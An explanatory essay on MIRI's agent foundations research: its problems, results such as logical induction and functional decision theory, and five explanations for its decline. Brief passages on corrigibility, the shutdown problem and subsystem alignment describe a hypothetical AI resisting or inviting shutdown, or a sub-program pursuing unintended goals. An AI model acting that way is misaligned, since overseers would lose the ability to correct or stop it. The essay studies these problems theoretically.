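# Why Agent Foundations Research Declined: Five Competing Explanations

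## The research programme and five explanations for its decline

Agent foundations is a field of AI safety research that uses mostly mathematics and philosophy to develop a basic theory of agents. It studies what it would mean for a machine to reason well, decide well and trust its own reasoning while being part of the world it acts on. The field began at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, as groundwork for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want from them. It was MIRI's main work from 2013 until 2017, and by mid-2024 MIRI no longer had an agent foundations team. Some of the researchers have continued the work outside MIRI.

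MIRI is older than the programme. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded it in 2000, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible. Yudkowsky assumed at first that greater intelligence would bring better morals. He gave up that idea, and around 2003 the institute turned to how to make such an AI safe. From about 2006 to 2012, as MIRI recalled in a strategy update of January 2024, it mostly tried to build communities of people who cared about existential risk and clear thinking. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the next change to 2013, when MIRI reduced its public outreach and turned to the mathematics of what it then called Friendly AI.

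*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), the programme's founding agenda, used the history of chess to explain why theory should be developed before anyone has a machine to apply it to. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board, as each step of a calculation follows from the last. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal solution, which was to lay out the tree of all possible continuations and work backwards from the ends. No computer can build the whole tree, but a programmer who understands the idea can tell why a practical shortcut ought to work, which Poe could not have done. Soares and Fallenstein wanted to do for general intelligence what Shannon did for chess. They granted that application has come before theory in many fields,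 and claimed only that certain insights have to come first where a mistake can cost lives.

MIRI called this kind of work deconfusion. Soares (2018), in *2018 update*, described it as becoming able to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". His example was infinity, which baffled the best mathematicians of 1700 but which a student can now handle. He did not expect solutions to tell engineers directly how to build a safe machine. That makes progress hard to judge from outside. Soares acknowledged this, noting that the evidence of progress was mostly abstract arguments, with few demonstrations.

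### The four problems of highly reliable agent design

The 2014 agenda had three parts. One concerned machines that tolerate correction by fallible programmers, and another concerned how to specify good goals. The largest, highly reliable agent design, concerned machines that can dependably pursue any goal at all, and it contained four problems.

The problem of realistic world-models is how a machine can learn about a world that contains it. In Ray Solomonoff's classic 1964 theory of learning, a predictor sits outside its environment, receives one bit at a time, and weighs every computable hypothesis, giving more weight to simpler ones. A real machine is part of its environment, and its goals have to refer to things in that environment. Suppose its designers tell it to make diamond, and define diamond as an arrangement of atoms. If the machine's best model of the world turns out to be quantum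 physics, it has to work out what in that model corresponds to atoms.

For decision theory, the agenda uses the example of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other whatever the other does, though both do better if both cooperate. When a program plays against an exact copy of itself, the standard causal method recommends betrayal because it holds the copy's move fixed while comparing options. But the copy will make the same move as the program, so the program does better by cooperating. Nobody had a satisfactory rule for the general case, in which the opponent might run the same algorithm in another programming language or match the player's move only 98% of the time.

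Logical uncertainty is doubt about what follows from facts one already knows. For example, a box might have one chute at the top and two at the bottom, with a complicated machine inside that determines which bottom chute a ball comes out of. An observer could have the full plans of the machine and still not know where the ball will come out, because working it out takes too long. Ordinary probability theory can't describe this observer's uncertainty, because it assumes that anyone who knows the plans also knows everything that follows from them.

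Soares and Fallenstein named the last problem Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard it is to predict anything smarter than oneself. Engineers can verify that a military drone will obey its rules of engagement. They can't verify an artificial general who is to run a whole war by working out all of its moves in advance, because anyone able to do that would not need the general. A machine that builds a smarter successor faces the same problem. It could try to justify trusting the successor by arguing that the successor reasons as it does and that its own reasoning is sound, so the successor's must be too. Results in logic from the 1930s show that a formal system that accepts this argument about itself becomes inconsistent. MIRI called this the Löbian obstacle.

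The name "agent foundations" came later than the problems. MIRI announced it as the paper's new title in a note of 15 July 2016 in *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014), to help readers distinguish the agenda from a machine learning agenda it was about to start. Rob Bensinger of MIRI has given the same reason and added that some people, he thought including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, found the name a better label for this sort of research. He has also said that "agency foundations" might have been better, because the aim was to understand planning, self-modelling and the like, and nobody should want the first general AI to be an agent in every sense. Bensinger uses the name for two mostly overlapping bodies of work, the 2014 problems and a later set called embedded agency.

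### Embedded agency

In 2017 Scott Garrabrant, a MIRI researcher, sorted the agenda into four new categories, according to MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018). He and Abram Demski published an introduction to them in 2018, which then came out as a paper, *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant 2019). The paper uses two characters. One of them, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and acts on it only through the controller, he can hold the whole game in his head, and he never has to think about himself. The theory of agents like Alexei is well developed. Its main example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of a learner that considers every computable environment and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. AIXI is uncomputable, so it could not exist in any of the environments it considers.

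Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She has no clearly defined inputs and outputs, she is smaller than her world and so cannot store an accurate model of it, she can alter herself, and she is made of the same kind of parts as everything around her. Demski and Garrabrant drew one research problem from each of these four facts, but they insisted that the problems are entangled.

Decision theory kept its old name. Embedded world-models took in logical uncertainty and the old problem of how a machine learns about a world it is part of. Robust delegation, the problem of handing power to a smarter successor, took in Vingean reflection, along with value learning and corrigibility (a machine's willingness to let people correct it), which came from the other parts of the 2014 agenda. Subsystem alignment was new. A machine whose goal is to save the world might set up a sub-program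 to make money, and the sub-program would pursue only money. Worse, a search through a rich enough space of programs can turn up one that pursues a goal nobody intended.

The five-and-ten problem shows how strange the embedded case is. A program must take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and its goal is to get as much money as possible. It has its own source code and that of its tiny world. It looks for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the 5 I get *x*, and if I take the 10 I get *y*". If it finds a proof in which *x* is larger than *y*, it takes the 5; otherwise it takes the 10. Given enough time to search, it takes the 5, although one would expect it to take the 10.

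The reason is Löb's theorem, □(□P → P) → □P, where □P means "P is provable". That is, if one can prove that a proof of P would make P true, one can prove P. Let P be the statement "if the program takes the 5 it gets 5, and if it takes the 10 it gets 0". If P had a proof, the program would find it and take the 5. The first half of P would then be true, and so would the second, because in logic an "if" with a false condition counts as true. So a proof of P would make P true, and the program can prove this by the same reasoning. By Löb's theorem P is therefore provable, and the program finds the proof and takes the 5. Giving the program more time to think does not help, because it makes the mistake by finding this proof.

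### What declined, and when

The outline, from MIRI's own announcements, is short.

- 2013 to 2016: agent foundations is MIRI's main research. The agenda appears in December 2014.
- 2017 to 2020: a new, engineering-heavy set of research directions takes first place, and agent foundations continues beside it.
- 2021 to 2022: MIRI supports both on a smaller scale. It keeps the agent foundations team at the same size and makes no effort to expand it.
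- 2023 to 2024: MIRI moves to policy and public communication, and at the end of June 2024 the team leaves.

"Decline" can refer to agent foundations' share of MIRI's effort, its share of the whole alignment field, or the number of people working on it. These did not all fall at the same time, and an explanation that fits one may not explain another.

The share of MIRI's effort spent on agent foundations fell earliest. In *New paper* (July 2016), MIRI announced that about half its research time would go to the machine-learning agenda and half to the old one. It cut back the machine-learning agenda in 2017, and the researchers who had worked on it moved to other projects. Newer directions that grew from ideas of Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Soares took its place. In November 2018 Soares still called the embedded agency problems "a major focus", but in its January 2024 update MIRI described the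 years 2017 to 2020 as a shift of its "primary focus" elsewhere. These descriptions can both be true if agent foundations had gone from MIRI's first priority to its second.

A smaller share need not mean less work, because MIRI was growing. It spent $1.73 million in 2016, according to its December fundraising appeal (MIRI 2017), and expected to spend about $3.5 million in 2018 (MIRI 2018). Half of the first sum and a quarter of the second are both about $870,000. The quarter is an invented figure, but it shows that agent foundations could have lost half its share of the budget while its funding stayed about the same.

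In December 2020, Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* that the confidential research that had displaced agent foundations, not agent foundations itself, had "largely failed". The confidential research sought a new basis for AI other than gradient descent, the method engineers use to train neural networks by adjusting them little by little to reduce their errors. MIRI (2020) named two pieces of theory as its most interesting public research of that year: Garrabrant's Cartesian Frames, and Infra-Bayesianism by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel.

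The number of researchers followed a different path. In 2017 MIRI hired engineers and mathematicians, including Demski and Sam Eisenstat. At the end of that year it set out to hire about ten more research staff over two years, most of them software engineers, and in 2018 it was still recruiting for agent foundations "though at a much slower pace". The team then stayed the same size until MIRI closed it, so MIRI's headcount looks like a plateau followed by a sudden drop, not a slow loss of interest. The drop also depends partly on how researchers are counted, since MIRI's June 2024 newsletter described the team as leaving to continue its work independently. Demski (2024), *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, describes MIRI as having "eliminated" the team. Demski had by then been out of a job for over a month, with no grant yet and a Patreon page for donations. MIRI's *September 2024 Newsletter*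 (2024) called the programme "recently discontinued".

The evidence on agent foundations' share of the whole field is thinner, and most of it concerns growth in the rest of the field. The *Timeline of AI safety* lists the launches of OpenAI in 2015, the Center for Human-Compatible AI in 2016, and Anthropic, the Alignment Research Center and Redwood Research in 2021. It also lists two 2017 grants from Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety research in the period: $30 million to OpenAI and $3.75 million to MIRI. As the field grew, a team that stayed the same size would have made up a smaller share of it every year. A list of launches and grants doesn't show how fast that share fell, and a large part of OpenAI's money never went to alignment.

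Counting papers would not settle it either. MIRI began withholding many of its results in early 2017, and it withheld its newer research most, so its public output made it look more devoted to theory than it was. At the end of 2018, when MIRI was well into recruiting engineers, the *2018 AI safety literature review and charity* (2018) still described it as a group focused on mathematics.

### Five causal claims

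Each of the usual explanations names a cause, and each can be put strongly enough to be wrong.

The intractability explanation is that the questions were too hard, or too badly posed, for a small group to answer at a useful rate. Results came slowly, and the people in charge reasonably concluded that the programme was unlikely to succeed.

According to the explanation based on money and luck, the programme depended on a few donors and a few unusual mathematicians, so a sceptical funder, a resignation or a swing in cryptocurrency prices could determine its size. On this account, it would have kept growing with better luck.

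One explanation for the decline is the rise of deep learning, the training of large neural networks on large amounts of data. On this view, engineers were building capable systems without designing the reasoning inside them, so a theory of ideal reasoners no longer seemed to apply. Researchers and grants went to prosaic alignment, the attempt to align AI built by scaling up known methods without new insight into intelligence.

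The explanation based on secrecy and strategic error is specific to MIRI. On this account, the institute withheld research and bet its growth on a project that failed, which cut it off from outside critics and recruits and let its best line of work stagnate.

One explanation is that timelines became shorter. Timelines are estimates of how long it will be until AI matches or exceeds people across the board, a point called artificial general intelligence (AGI). As MIRI's leaders came to expect AGI sooner, slow basic research no longer seemed able to finish in time.

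The five differ in what one should expect to find if each were the main cause:

| Main cause | Timing of the decline | Effect of more money | Researchers who carried on elsewhere | Other theoretical programmes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intractable problems | Effort falls after results dry up, whatever the AI industry is doing | Little: more salaries, the same stall | They stall too, or change the question | Those on the same problems stall; those on different problems may do well |
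| Money and luck | Cuts follow lost grants and departures | Large: hiring and results recover | They produce results but struggle for funds | Each rises and falls with its own donors |
| Rise of deep learning | Effort falls as neural networks succeed, from 2016 on | Little, unless the theory is about trained systems | They turn to questions about neural networks | Those with a link to neural networks grow, and the rest shrink |
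| Secrecy and strategic error | The fall starts with MIRI's choices of 2017 and is worst at MIRI | Little while MIRI makes the same choices; more if it goes elsewhere | They do better once they publish openly | No harm to those that kept publishing |
| Short timelines | Cuts follow shorter forecasts, not poor results | Little: years are what is scarce | Those with longer forecasts carry on | All slow programmes lose support at about the same time |

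The timing column is the least useful for separating explanations of the start of the decline, because too much happened in 2016 and 2017. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) reported that senior staff now thought shorter timelines more likely, partly because of the victories of DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, and that the institute would keep its new exploratory research private. That one document covers three of the five proposed causes. The dates are evidence against a plain shortage of money, because 2017 was also MIRI's best fundraising year to that point, with $5.85 million, more than two and a half times the 2016 total. The other three columns separate the explanations better, and the useful evidence for them is mostly from after 2020.

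The causes can also work together, as a crude model shows. Suppose a problem needs *N* researcher-years, a team supplies *n* of them a year, and AGI is *T* years away. The work finishes in time only if *N*/*n* is less than *T*. Intractable problems make *N* large, and short timelines reduce *T*. Lack of money keeps *n* small, and so does secrecy, because it turns away outside help. Deep learning doesn't change the inequality but makes the answer less valuable. With made-up numbers, a team of five would take 20 years to solve a problem that needs 100 researcher-years, which is soon enough if AGI is 25 years away but not if it is ten. In the second case, there is little point in arguing over whether the problem was too hard or the time too short, since changing either one enough would have let the project finish in time. Real research does not divide this neatly. Soares wrote in 2018 that MIRI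 had only known how to speed up the older work with a rather unusual kind of mathematician, which means that money alone could not buy a larger *n*.

The deep learning and short timelines explanations are related. AlphaGo changed forecasts at MIRI, so deep learning was a cause of short timelines there as well as a rival explanation for the decline. But with fifty years to spare, someone who thinks neural networks made the theory irrelevant would still drop it, while someone who only thinks time is short would go back to it.

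MIRI's stated reason for ending the team in 2024 was that such work would probably not yield enough in the time available, but other conditions also made the decision attractive. MIRI had gone several years without trying to expand the team, and in 2023 it had found policymakers and the public more willing to listen than it expected, which gave it something else to do. Not everyone who shared its alarm reached the same conclusion. Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI staff member, dissented in the January 2024 update, arguing that MIRI had a greater advantage in research and that its experience in agent foundations could help produce theory for use in regulation. A reader commenting on the June newsletter, which MIRI (2024) posted to the forum LessWrong, asked why an organisation campaigning for a pause in AI development would stop hosting the research that a pause is meant to leave time for.

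## 2013–2016: What the original agenda solved

If the problems were intractable, we would expect little progress in the first four years. That is easier to check than in most research because the founders wrote down what they were trying to do. Soares and Fallenstein listed fourteen technical problems and one philosophical one. Eight of the technical problems are about highly reliable agent design, three are about machines that accept correction or do little damage, and three are about how a machine could learn what people value. The philosophical problem is what to do when unsure about morality itself.

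They picked problems they thought tractable, meaning concrete questions on which somebody could make progress straight away. They wrote that the problems seemed open to progress soon, "though it is less clear whether they can be fully solved". So it matters both how far the work got and whether a full solution was ever in sight. The answers differ a good deal between the Löbian obstacle, logical uncertainty and decision theory.

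### Trusting a successor

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the Löbian obstacle in 2013. In their setup, a machine with a goal G performs an action b only if it has proved, in some formal system T, that b achieves G. The machine considers building a successor that thinks faster and better but follows the same rule in the same system. It may build the successor only if it can prove that doing so achieves G.

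The first machine cannot go through a smarter successor's future actions one by one, so its proof has to be general. From the successor's code, it can establish that the successor will do b only if T proves "b achieves G". It then has to conclude that b achieves G. If P stands for "b achieves G", this step requires □P → P (if T proves P, then P is true) for every b the successor might choose.

Löb's theorem rules this step out, because T proves □P → P only where it also proves P. The first machine can therefore verify the successor's choice of b only if it has already proved that b achieves G. It might manage this for a few sensible actions. For a bad action, such as setting fire to the laboratory, there is no proof to find, so the machine cannot prove even that if T proves the fire achieves G, then the fire does achieve G. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), a paper about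 reasoning that falls short of proof, states the general rule that a proof system cannot establish its own reliability about a statement unless it already proves the statement.

The proof of Löb's theorem is short, and every repair has to block one of its steps. Suppose T proves □P → P. Logicians can build a self-referential sentence S equivalent to "if S is provable, then P".

1. T proves that S is equivalent to □S → P. T also proves that this equivalence is provable, by a rule called necessitation: whatever T proves, T proves to be provable.
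2. Suppose S is provable. Then □S → P is provable too, because provable statements can be combined by ordinary inference (axiom K).
3. If S is provable, then it is provable that S is provable (axiom 4).
4. From steps 2 and 3, if S is provable, P is provable.
5. By the starting assumption, if P is provable, P is true. So if S is provable, P is true.
6. But step 5 is just what S states. T has therefore proved S, which makes S provable, and by step 5 P follows. T has proved P.

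A logic in which agents can trust their own conclusions must therefore lack at least one of necessitation, axiom K, axiom 4 and self-referring sentences. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the usual logics of knowledge and belief, which underlie most models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy, contain the first three. These logics become inconsistent when an agent can form sentences like S about its own beliefs. The paper offers two new logics that avoid this and still give a defensible picture of human-like knowledge and belief. Researchers were still proving new results about the problem eleven years after Yudkowsky and Herreshoff posed it.

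The early repairs all had drawbacks. The simplest gives each successor a weaker system. Let T₁ be an ordinary system, let T₂ be T₁ plus the assumption that whatever T₁ proves is true, let T₃ extend T₂ in the same way, and so on. A machine using T₁₀ can trust a successor using T₉ without paradox, but that successor can only trust a machine using T₈. After nine generations, the machine uses T₁ and cannot trust any successor. The goal was also to build successors that reason better, and this repair makes each one weaker.

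*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) instead restricts what the successor may do. The difficulty arises because the first agent must affirm every judgement its successor might ever make. If the successor may only think, and the first agent decides whether to act on each conclusion, the first agent can judge the conclusions one at a time, which is much easier. For a machine that rewrites itself, this could mean a ban on changing certain parts of its own code. The drawback is that the smarter successor never acts on its own authority, which is fine for an adviser but would not work for Soares and Fallenstein's example of an artificial general running a war.

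Too much trust in a successor also causes problems. A machine might have the goal that somebody presses a button, today or later. If it fully trusts its successor to achieve the goal, it can prove that the button will get pressed even if it does nothing today, so it does nothing. The successor reasons the same way about its own successor, and nobody ever presses the button. Fallenstein showed in 2014 that this procrastination also occurs in an early system that uses probabilities instead of proofs. Soares and Fallenstein cited the result as a warning that the obstacle is not just a quirk of formal logic.

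Still, ZFC, the standard axiom system of mathematics, can prove that any finite set of its own axioms is consistent, though it cannot prove this of all its axioms together. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* suggests that a reasoner that works with estimates might avoid the problem altogether. Such a reasoner could raise its estimate of X after learning only that an argument for X being large exists, without seeing the argument. Nothing like Löb's theorem seems to forbid this, but nobody has a clear enough idea of how such a reasoner would work to investigate it properly.

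### Logical induction

Logical uncertainty went much better. The statistician I. J. Good recognised the problem in 1950. Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If φ is true, then 1 + 1 = 2 logically implies it. Probability theory requires a claim to be at least as probable as anything that implies it, so a perfect reasoner must be as sure of φ as it is that 1 + 1 = 2, without having worked out any digits of π.

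Soares and Fallenstein divided the problem into two questions. The first was how a reasoner can assign sensible probabilities before it has had time to spot every contradiction, and the second was what probabilities it should start with, known as its prior. Marcus Hutter and colleagues had defined an attractive prior in 2013, but Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved that same year that no program could even approximate it. Demski and Paul Christiano had proposed others. Soares and Fallenstein found none of them fully satisfactory, and said it was unclear which properties a prior should have or which it could have at the same time.

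*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) replaced the wish list with one criterion, based on a stock market in mathematical statements. Every statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. Each day the reasoner posts a price for every statement, and a price of 75 cents means that it gives the statement a probability of 75%. A slow process publishes theorems. By day *n*, for example, it might have published everything provable from the standard axioms of arithmetic in at most *n* characters. Traders buy and sell at the posted prices. A trader can be any program that computes its trades in a time that grows no faster than some polynomial in *n*.

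Each day, the theorems published so far rule out some ways of assigning true or false to statements. A trader *exploits* the market if its net worth, across all days and all assignments still possible on each day, never falls below some fixed amount but has no upper limit. A reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no trader of this kind exploits it.

Suppose that a slow computer program gives one output for each number fed into it. The statements "the output for 7 is 0" and "the output for 7 is 1" cannot both be true. If the reasoner prices both at $1, a trader can sell one share of each for $2 and owe at most $1 once deduction has shown this. The criterion allows this single mistake because it only rules out unlimited profit. But if the reasoner repeats the mistake for 8, 9 and every later number, the trader's winnings grow without limit. A logical inductor must therefore stop making the mistake,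 and it must do so by noticing the pattern, because it cannot wait for the program to finish running on each number.

This generalises to any pattern that a fast program can pick out, which is why so much follows from one criterion. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that:

- the probabilities become logically consistent in the limit, so that if one statement implies another, the second ends up at least as probable as the first;
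- if the late digits of π really are hard to predict, the probability that a late digit is a 7 settles at about 10%;
- given enough time, the reasoner predicts sequences of observations better than Solomonoff's ideal predictor, which no computer can run;
- the reasoner comes to know what its own probabilities are, and trusts its later judgements over its present ones.

The last of these bears on the Löbian obstacle, and a self-referring sentence shows how the reasoner avoids paradox. Take a sentence that is true if and only if its own price is below 50 cents. If the price is below 50 cents, traders can get rich by buying it, and if it is 50 cents or more, they can get rich by selling, so no price works. Garrabrant and colleagues avoided this problem by requiring a trader's orders to change smoothly with the price. A trader that buys at 40 cents and sells at 60 must then do neither at some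 price in between. In effect, traders see prices only to a finite precision, and the price can settle so close to 50 cents that none of them can profit. The inductor's trust is approximate, unlike the certainty required of the logician's successor, and that is enough to keep it consistent.

The construction that proves a logical inductor can exist has three parts. The first lists every fast trader by pairing each possible program with each possible time limit. The second puts each trader on a budget, shrinking its trades so it can never lose more than a fixed amount. It then merges the budgeted traders into one firm, giving less and less weight to those further down the list, so that if any single trader could exploit the market, the firm could too. The third part sets each day's prices to limit the firm's profit. It raises prices where the firm would buy and lowers them where it would sell.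 Because the firm's orders change smoothly as prices change, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some set of prices is left unchanged by this adjustment. At those prices the firm buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it cannot gain whatever turns out to be true. A computer can find prices close enough to these to hold the firm's profit on day *n* to 2⁻ⁿ dollars. Its total profit therefore never exceeds a dollar, so neither the firm nor any single trader can exploit the market.

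A computer can follow this procedure, but it is too slow to be practical. It finds the prices by brute force, trying possible lists of prices until one passes. Each list must pass under every assignment of true and false to the statements the firm is trading, and thirty statements already have more than a billion assignments. There are also many price lists to try. On day *n*, the firm contains the first *n* traders on the list of traders.

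Nearly all of the guarantees hold in the limit, with poor bounds on how long one must wait, and faster hardware would not fix this. Because the criterion rules out only unlimited profits, one can replace the prices of the first million days with nonsense and still have a logical inductor. The criterion also does not specify which questions are worth thinking about. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledged all this and called the result "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) gave a shorter account with the same criterion.

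Logical induction is impractical, but that isn't a failure by the agenda's own standard. The agenda asked for something like Shannon's complete tree of chess moves, which was impractical too. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti justified ordinary probability theory by showing that an opponent can offer anyone who breaks its rules a set of bets that they will accept and that loses for certain. Garrabrant and colleagues based their criterion on the same argument but limited the opponents to those who can calculate their bets in reasonable time. A programmer can turn Shannon's tree into a usable chess program by cutting it off after a few moves and estimating who is winning, but no comparable shortcut from logical induction has come into use.

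### Decision theory and the missing counterfactuals

In decision theory, the team found attractive answers to particular cases but no general method. The difficulty is that a decision-maker has to ask what would happen if it acted differently. A deterministic program will take exactly one action, so every other option it considers is something that never happens. In the five-and-ten problem, a program choosing between $5 and $10 takes the $5 because it can prove an absurd statement about what would follow from taking the $10.

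An obvious fix is to have the program defy such proofs. If it ever finds a proof that it will not take some action, it immediately takes that action. As long as its logic is sound, no such proof can then exist, and the spurious argument for the $5 fails. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020), a collection of flaws that even a highly capable system might have, shows that this fix has its own problem, called the troll bridge. A troll will blow up a bridge if the program crosses because the program's logic is inconsistent, and will otherwise leave the bridge alone. Suppose the program could prove that crossing leads to an explosion. It would then cross only to defy a proof that it would not cross. Crossing would make that proof's conclusion false, so the program's logic would be inconsistent and the troll would blow up the bridge. A proof that crossing is fatal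 would therefore make crossing fatal, and by Löb's theorem the proof exists. The program never crosses, even though the bridge is safe.

Löb's theorem also led to the programme's most elegant positive result. Mihály Bárász, Christiano, Fallenstein and others studied programs that play the prisoner's dilemma after reading each other's code. Consider a program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Suppose two such programs meet, and let P be the statement that both cooperate. If there is a proof of P, both programs find it and cooperate, so a proof of P would make P true. By Löb's theorem, P is therefore provable, and both programs cooperate. Their code can differ as long as both follow this rule. A defector cannot exploit them, because there is no valid proof that it will cooperate. The group wrote a working implementation, and in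 2016 Andrew Critch extended the result to programs that search only for proofs up to a limited length.

These programs follow a fixed rule and never compare their options, so they do not answer the general question. Yudkowsky and Soares tried to answer it in 2017 with functional decision theory, which builds on the updateless decision theory of Wei Dai. It treats a decision as the output of a mathematical function, and recommends the action *a* that maximises

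E[V | do(F(x) = a)]

where V is the value of the outcome, x is what the agent has observed, F is the agent's decision function, and "do" means supposing that F gives the output *a* and working out the consequences. The causal theory puts "do(the agent's act = a)" in the same place, and so changes only the agent's own movements. Changing the output of F changes it everywhere that F is computed. An agent facing its exact copy thus compares both cooperating with both betraying, and cooperates.

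Functional decision theory differs from evidential decision theory, which judges acts by what they are evidence for. Suppose a gene causes both a taste for smoking and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. A follower of evidential decision theory would give up smoking, since smokers are more likely to have the gene. A follower of functional decision theory would keep smoking, because the output of her decision function has no effect on her genes. Her choice does matter when someone has predicted it. Suppose a driver finds her stranded in the desert and will take her to town only if he predicts that she will pay him $1,000 on arrival. Once in town, causal and evidential decision theory would both advise her to keep the money. An accurate driver therefore leaves people who follow those theories in the desert but rescues a follower of functional decision theory, who would pay.

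In all of these cases it is obvious what depends on the decision function and what doesn't. The formula needs that information, and nobody knows how to produce it in general. For example, if the other player runs a different program that reaches its answer by a longer route, it is unclear whether its output would change if F's did. Answering this requires knowing what else would be true if a certain mathematical fact were false, and ordinary logic doesn't help because it lets everything follow from a falsehood. Soares and Fallenstein had named this the problem of logical counterfactuals in 2014. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledged that they had no general solution, and Demski and Garrabrant still counted it among the open problems of embedded agency.

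Logical induction does not fix the theory either. Its market can price "the program gets $10" on condition that the program takes the $10 bill. But if the program never takes that bill, bets made on that condition never pay out, so no trader can profit by correcting a wrong price, and the five-and-ten problem returns.

### The scorecard

Researchers made less progress on the remaining problems. In 2015 Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Christiano described the reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can consult the device, and answers at random where a definite answer would produce a paradox. Agents with access to it can include one another among their hypotheses, which earlier ideal agents could not do. This partly addresses the problem of learning about a world that contains the learner. However, no computer could run the device exactly, and the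 agents are still not made of the same parts as their world.

The agenda's main exercise on correction was the shutdown problem, which was to design preferences that make a machine shut down when someone presses a button, without giving it a reason to cause or prevent the press. Stuart Armstrong's method, utility indifference, adjusts the machine's goals so that it expects to do equally well whether or not the button is pressed. The machine then also has no reason to keep the button working, and Soares and Fallenstein called the method a partial solution.

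The table lists a grade for each of the fourteen technical problems. "Solved in principle" means someone has proved an idealised answer correct, whether or not anyone could run it.

| Problem | What it asks | End of 2016 | Since then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalized induction | How can a learner model a world that contains it? | Partly solved | Open in general |
| Ontology identification | How can a machine find the objects its goal refers to when its picture of the world changes? | Open | Open; the Alignment Research Center took up a close relative in 2021 |
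| Theory of counterfactuals | What would happen if the agent acted otherwise? | Partly solved | Functional decision theory covers cases where the dependence is known |
| Logical counterfactuals | What would follow if a mathematical fact were different? | Open | Open |
| Impossible possibilities | How can a reasoner assign probabilities before it has found all the contradictions? | Solved in principle | No practical method |
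| Logical priors | Which probabilities should it start with? | Solved in principle | No practical method |
| Vingean reflection | How can an agent reason about a smarter one? | Partly solved | Open in general |
| Löbian obstacle | How can it trust an agent that reasons as it does? | Partly solved, at a price | New partial repairs, up to 2024 |
| Corrigibility | What reasoning leads a machine to accept correction? | Open | Open |
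| Utility indifference | Can its goals be switched without its resisting or inviting the switch? | Partly solved | Partly solved |
| Domesticity | How can it be made to have little impact? | Open | Several proposed measures of impact, none decisive |
| Multi-level world-models | How can it build up concepts from raw data that its goals can refer to? | Open | Open |
| Ambiguity identification | How can it notice what its training examples leave undecided? | Open | Moved to the machine-learning agenda of 2016 |
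| Operator modelling | How can it infer what its operators want? | Open | Open in general |

By the end of 2016, two problems were solved in principle, five were partly solved, and seven were still open, with no real result. The open problems included only two of the eight in highly reliable agent design but five of the six outside it. This difference mainly reflects where the team put its effort. Of the six supporting papers published with the agenda, one was on corrigibility and one on value learning, but most of the team's later theorems concerned highly reliable agent design.

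Even among the core problems, earlier work seems to have mattered. Logicians and statisticians had worked on logical uncertainty for decades and had at least argued about what a good answer would look like, so Garrabrant and colleagues could check their criterion against a long list of properties other people had asked for. Logical counterfactuals had no such body of agreed requirements, and a proposed theory of them can be checked against little beyond a few puzzles like the five-and-ten.

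### What it cost

Very few people did this work. Soares and Fallenstein wrote the agenda, and five people wrote *Logical Induction*. MIRI's research team probably averaged four to six people from 2013 to 2016, a guess based on author lists and MIRI's reported growth. That makes sixteen to twenty-four researcher-years, about the working time of four doctorates. The true total is a little higher because outside collaborators such as Christiano contributed to some of the theorems. In that time the programme produced an answer in principle to a question open since 1950, a new result in game theory, and several partial repairs to a paradox about self-trust. By the standards of theoretical computer science, it is hard to call this low output for the time spent.

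The timing also counts against a simple version of the intractability explanation, in which poor results caused the first cut. The cut came while the research was still producing results. In July 2016, when MIRI announced that it was moving half its research time to machine learning, it also reported "a major breakthrough in logical uncertainty" that it would publish within weeks.

The intractability explanation is stronger for the later years. The logical counterfactuals problem was no closer to a solution in 2018 than in 2014, and the other results, like logical induction, gave a beautiful answer in the limit but nothing a programmer could use. Someone might reasonably have concluded in 2020 that the easy theorems had already been proved. That would explain why MIRI did not return to the programme, but not why it first turned away.

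### Whether intelligence allows a simple theory

More fundamentally, critics expect the programme to fail because they think intelligence is a collection of special abilities built up by evolution or training. In their view, any theory short enough to write on a page must assume away most of what makes a real mind work. Yudkowsky, by contrast, has compared the programme's aim to Newtonian mechanics, in which a few equations cover both cannonballs and planets. The assumptions behind the programme's results partly support the critics. Logical induction needs unlimited time, reflective oracles need an impossible device, and functional decision theory needs someone to specify what depends on what. If the critics are right, more theorems of the same kind will not help, and researchers would learn more by studying human brains.

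Richard Ngo, who once worked at DeepMind, answered this in 2026. He argued that before Newton, motion looked far too complicated for a law as simple as force equals mass times acceleration, and that nobody before Darwin would have expected so short an explanation for the variety of living things. Turing machines gave a similarly simple account of mathematical calculation, as expected utility theory did of rational choice. The greatest theories compress the world more than almost anyone could imagine beforehand. It is therefore very hard to tell whether a subject is truly messy or just not yet understood, and in many fields people who bet that it was truly messy have been wrong. Ngo now works on agent foundations, so he is not a neutral judge, but he says he was dismissive of it for his first five years in AI safety.

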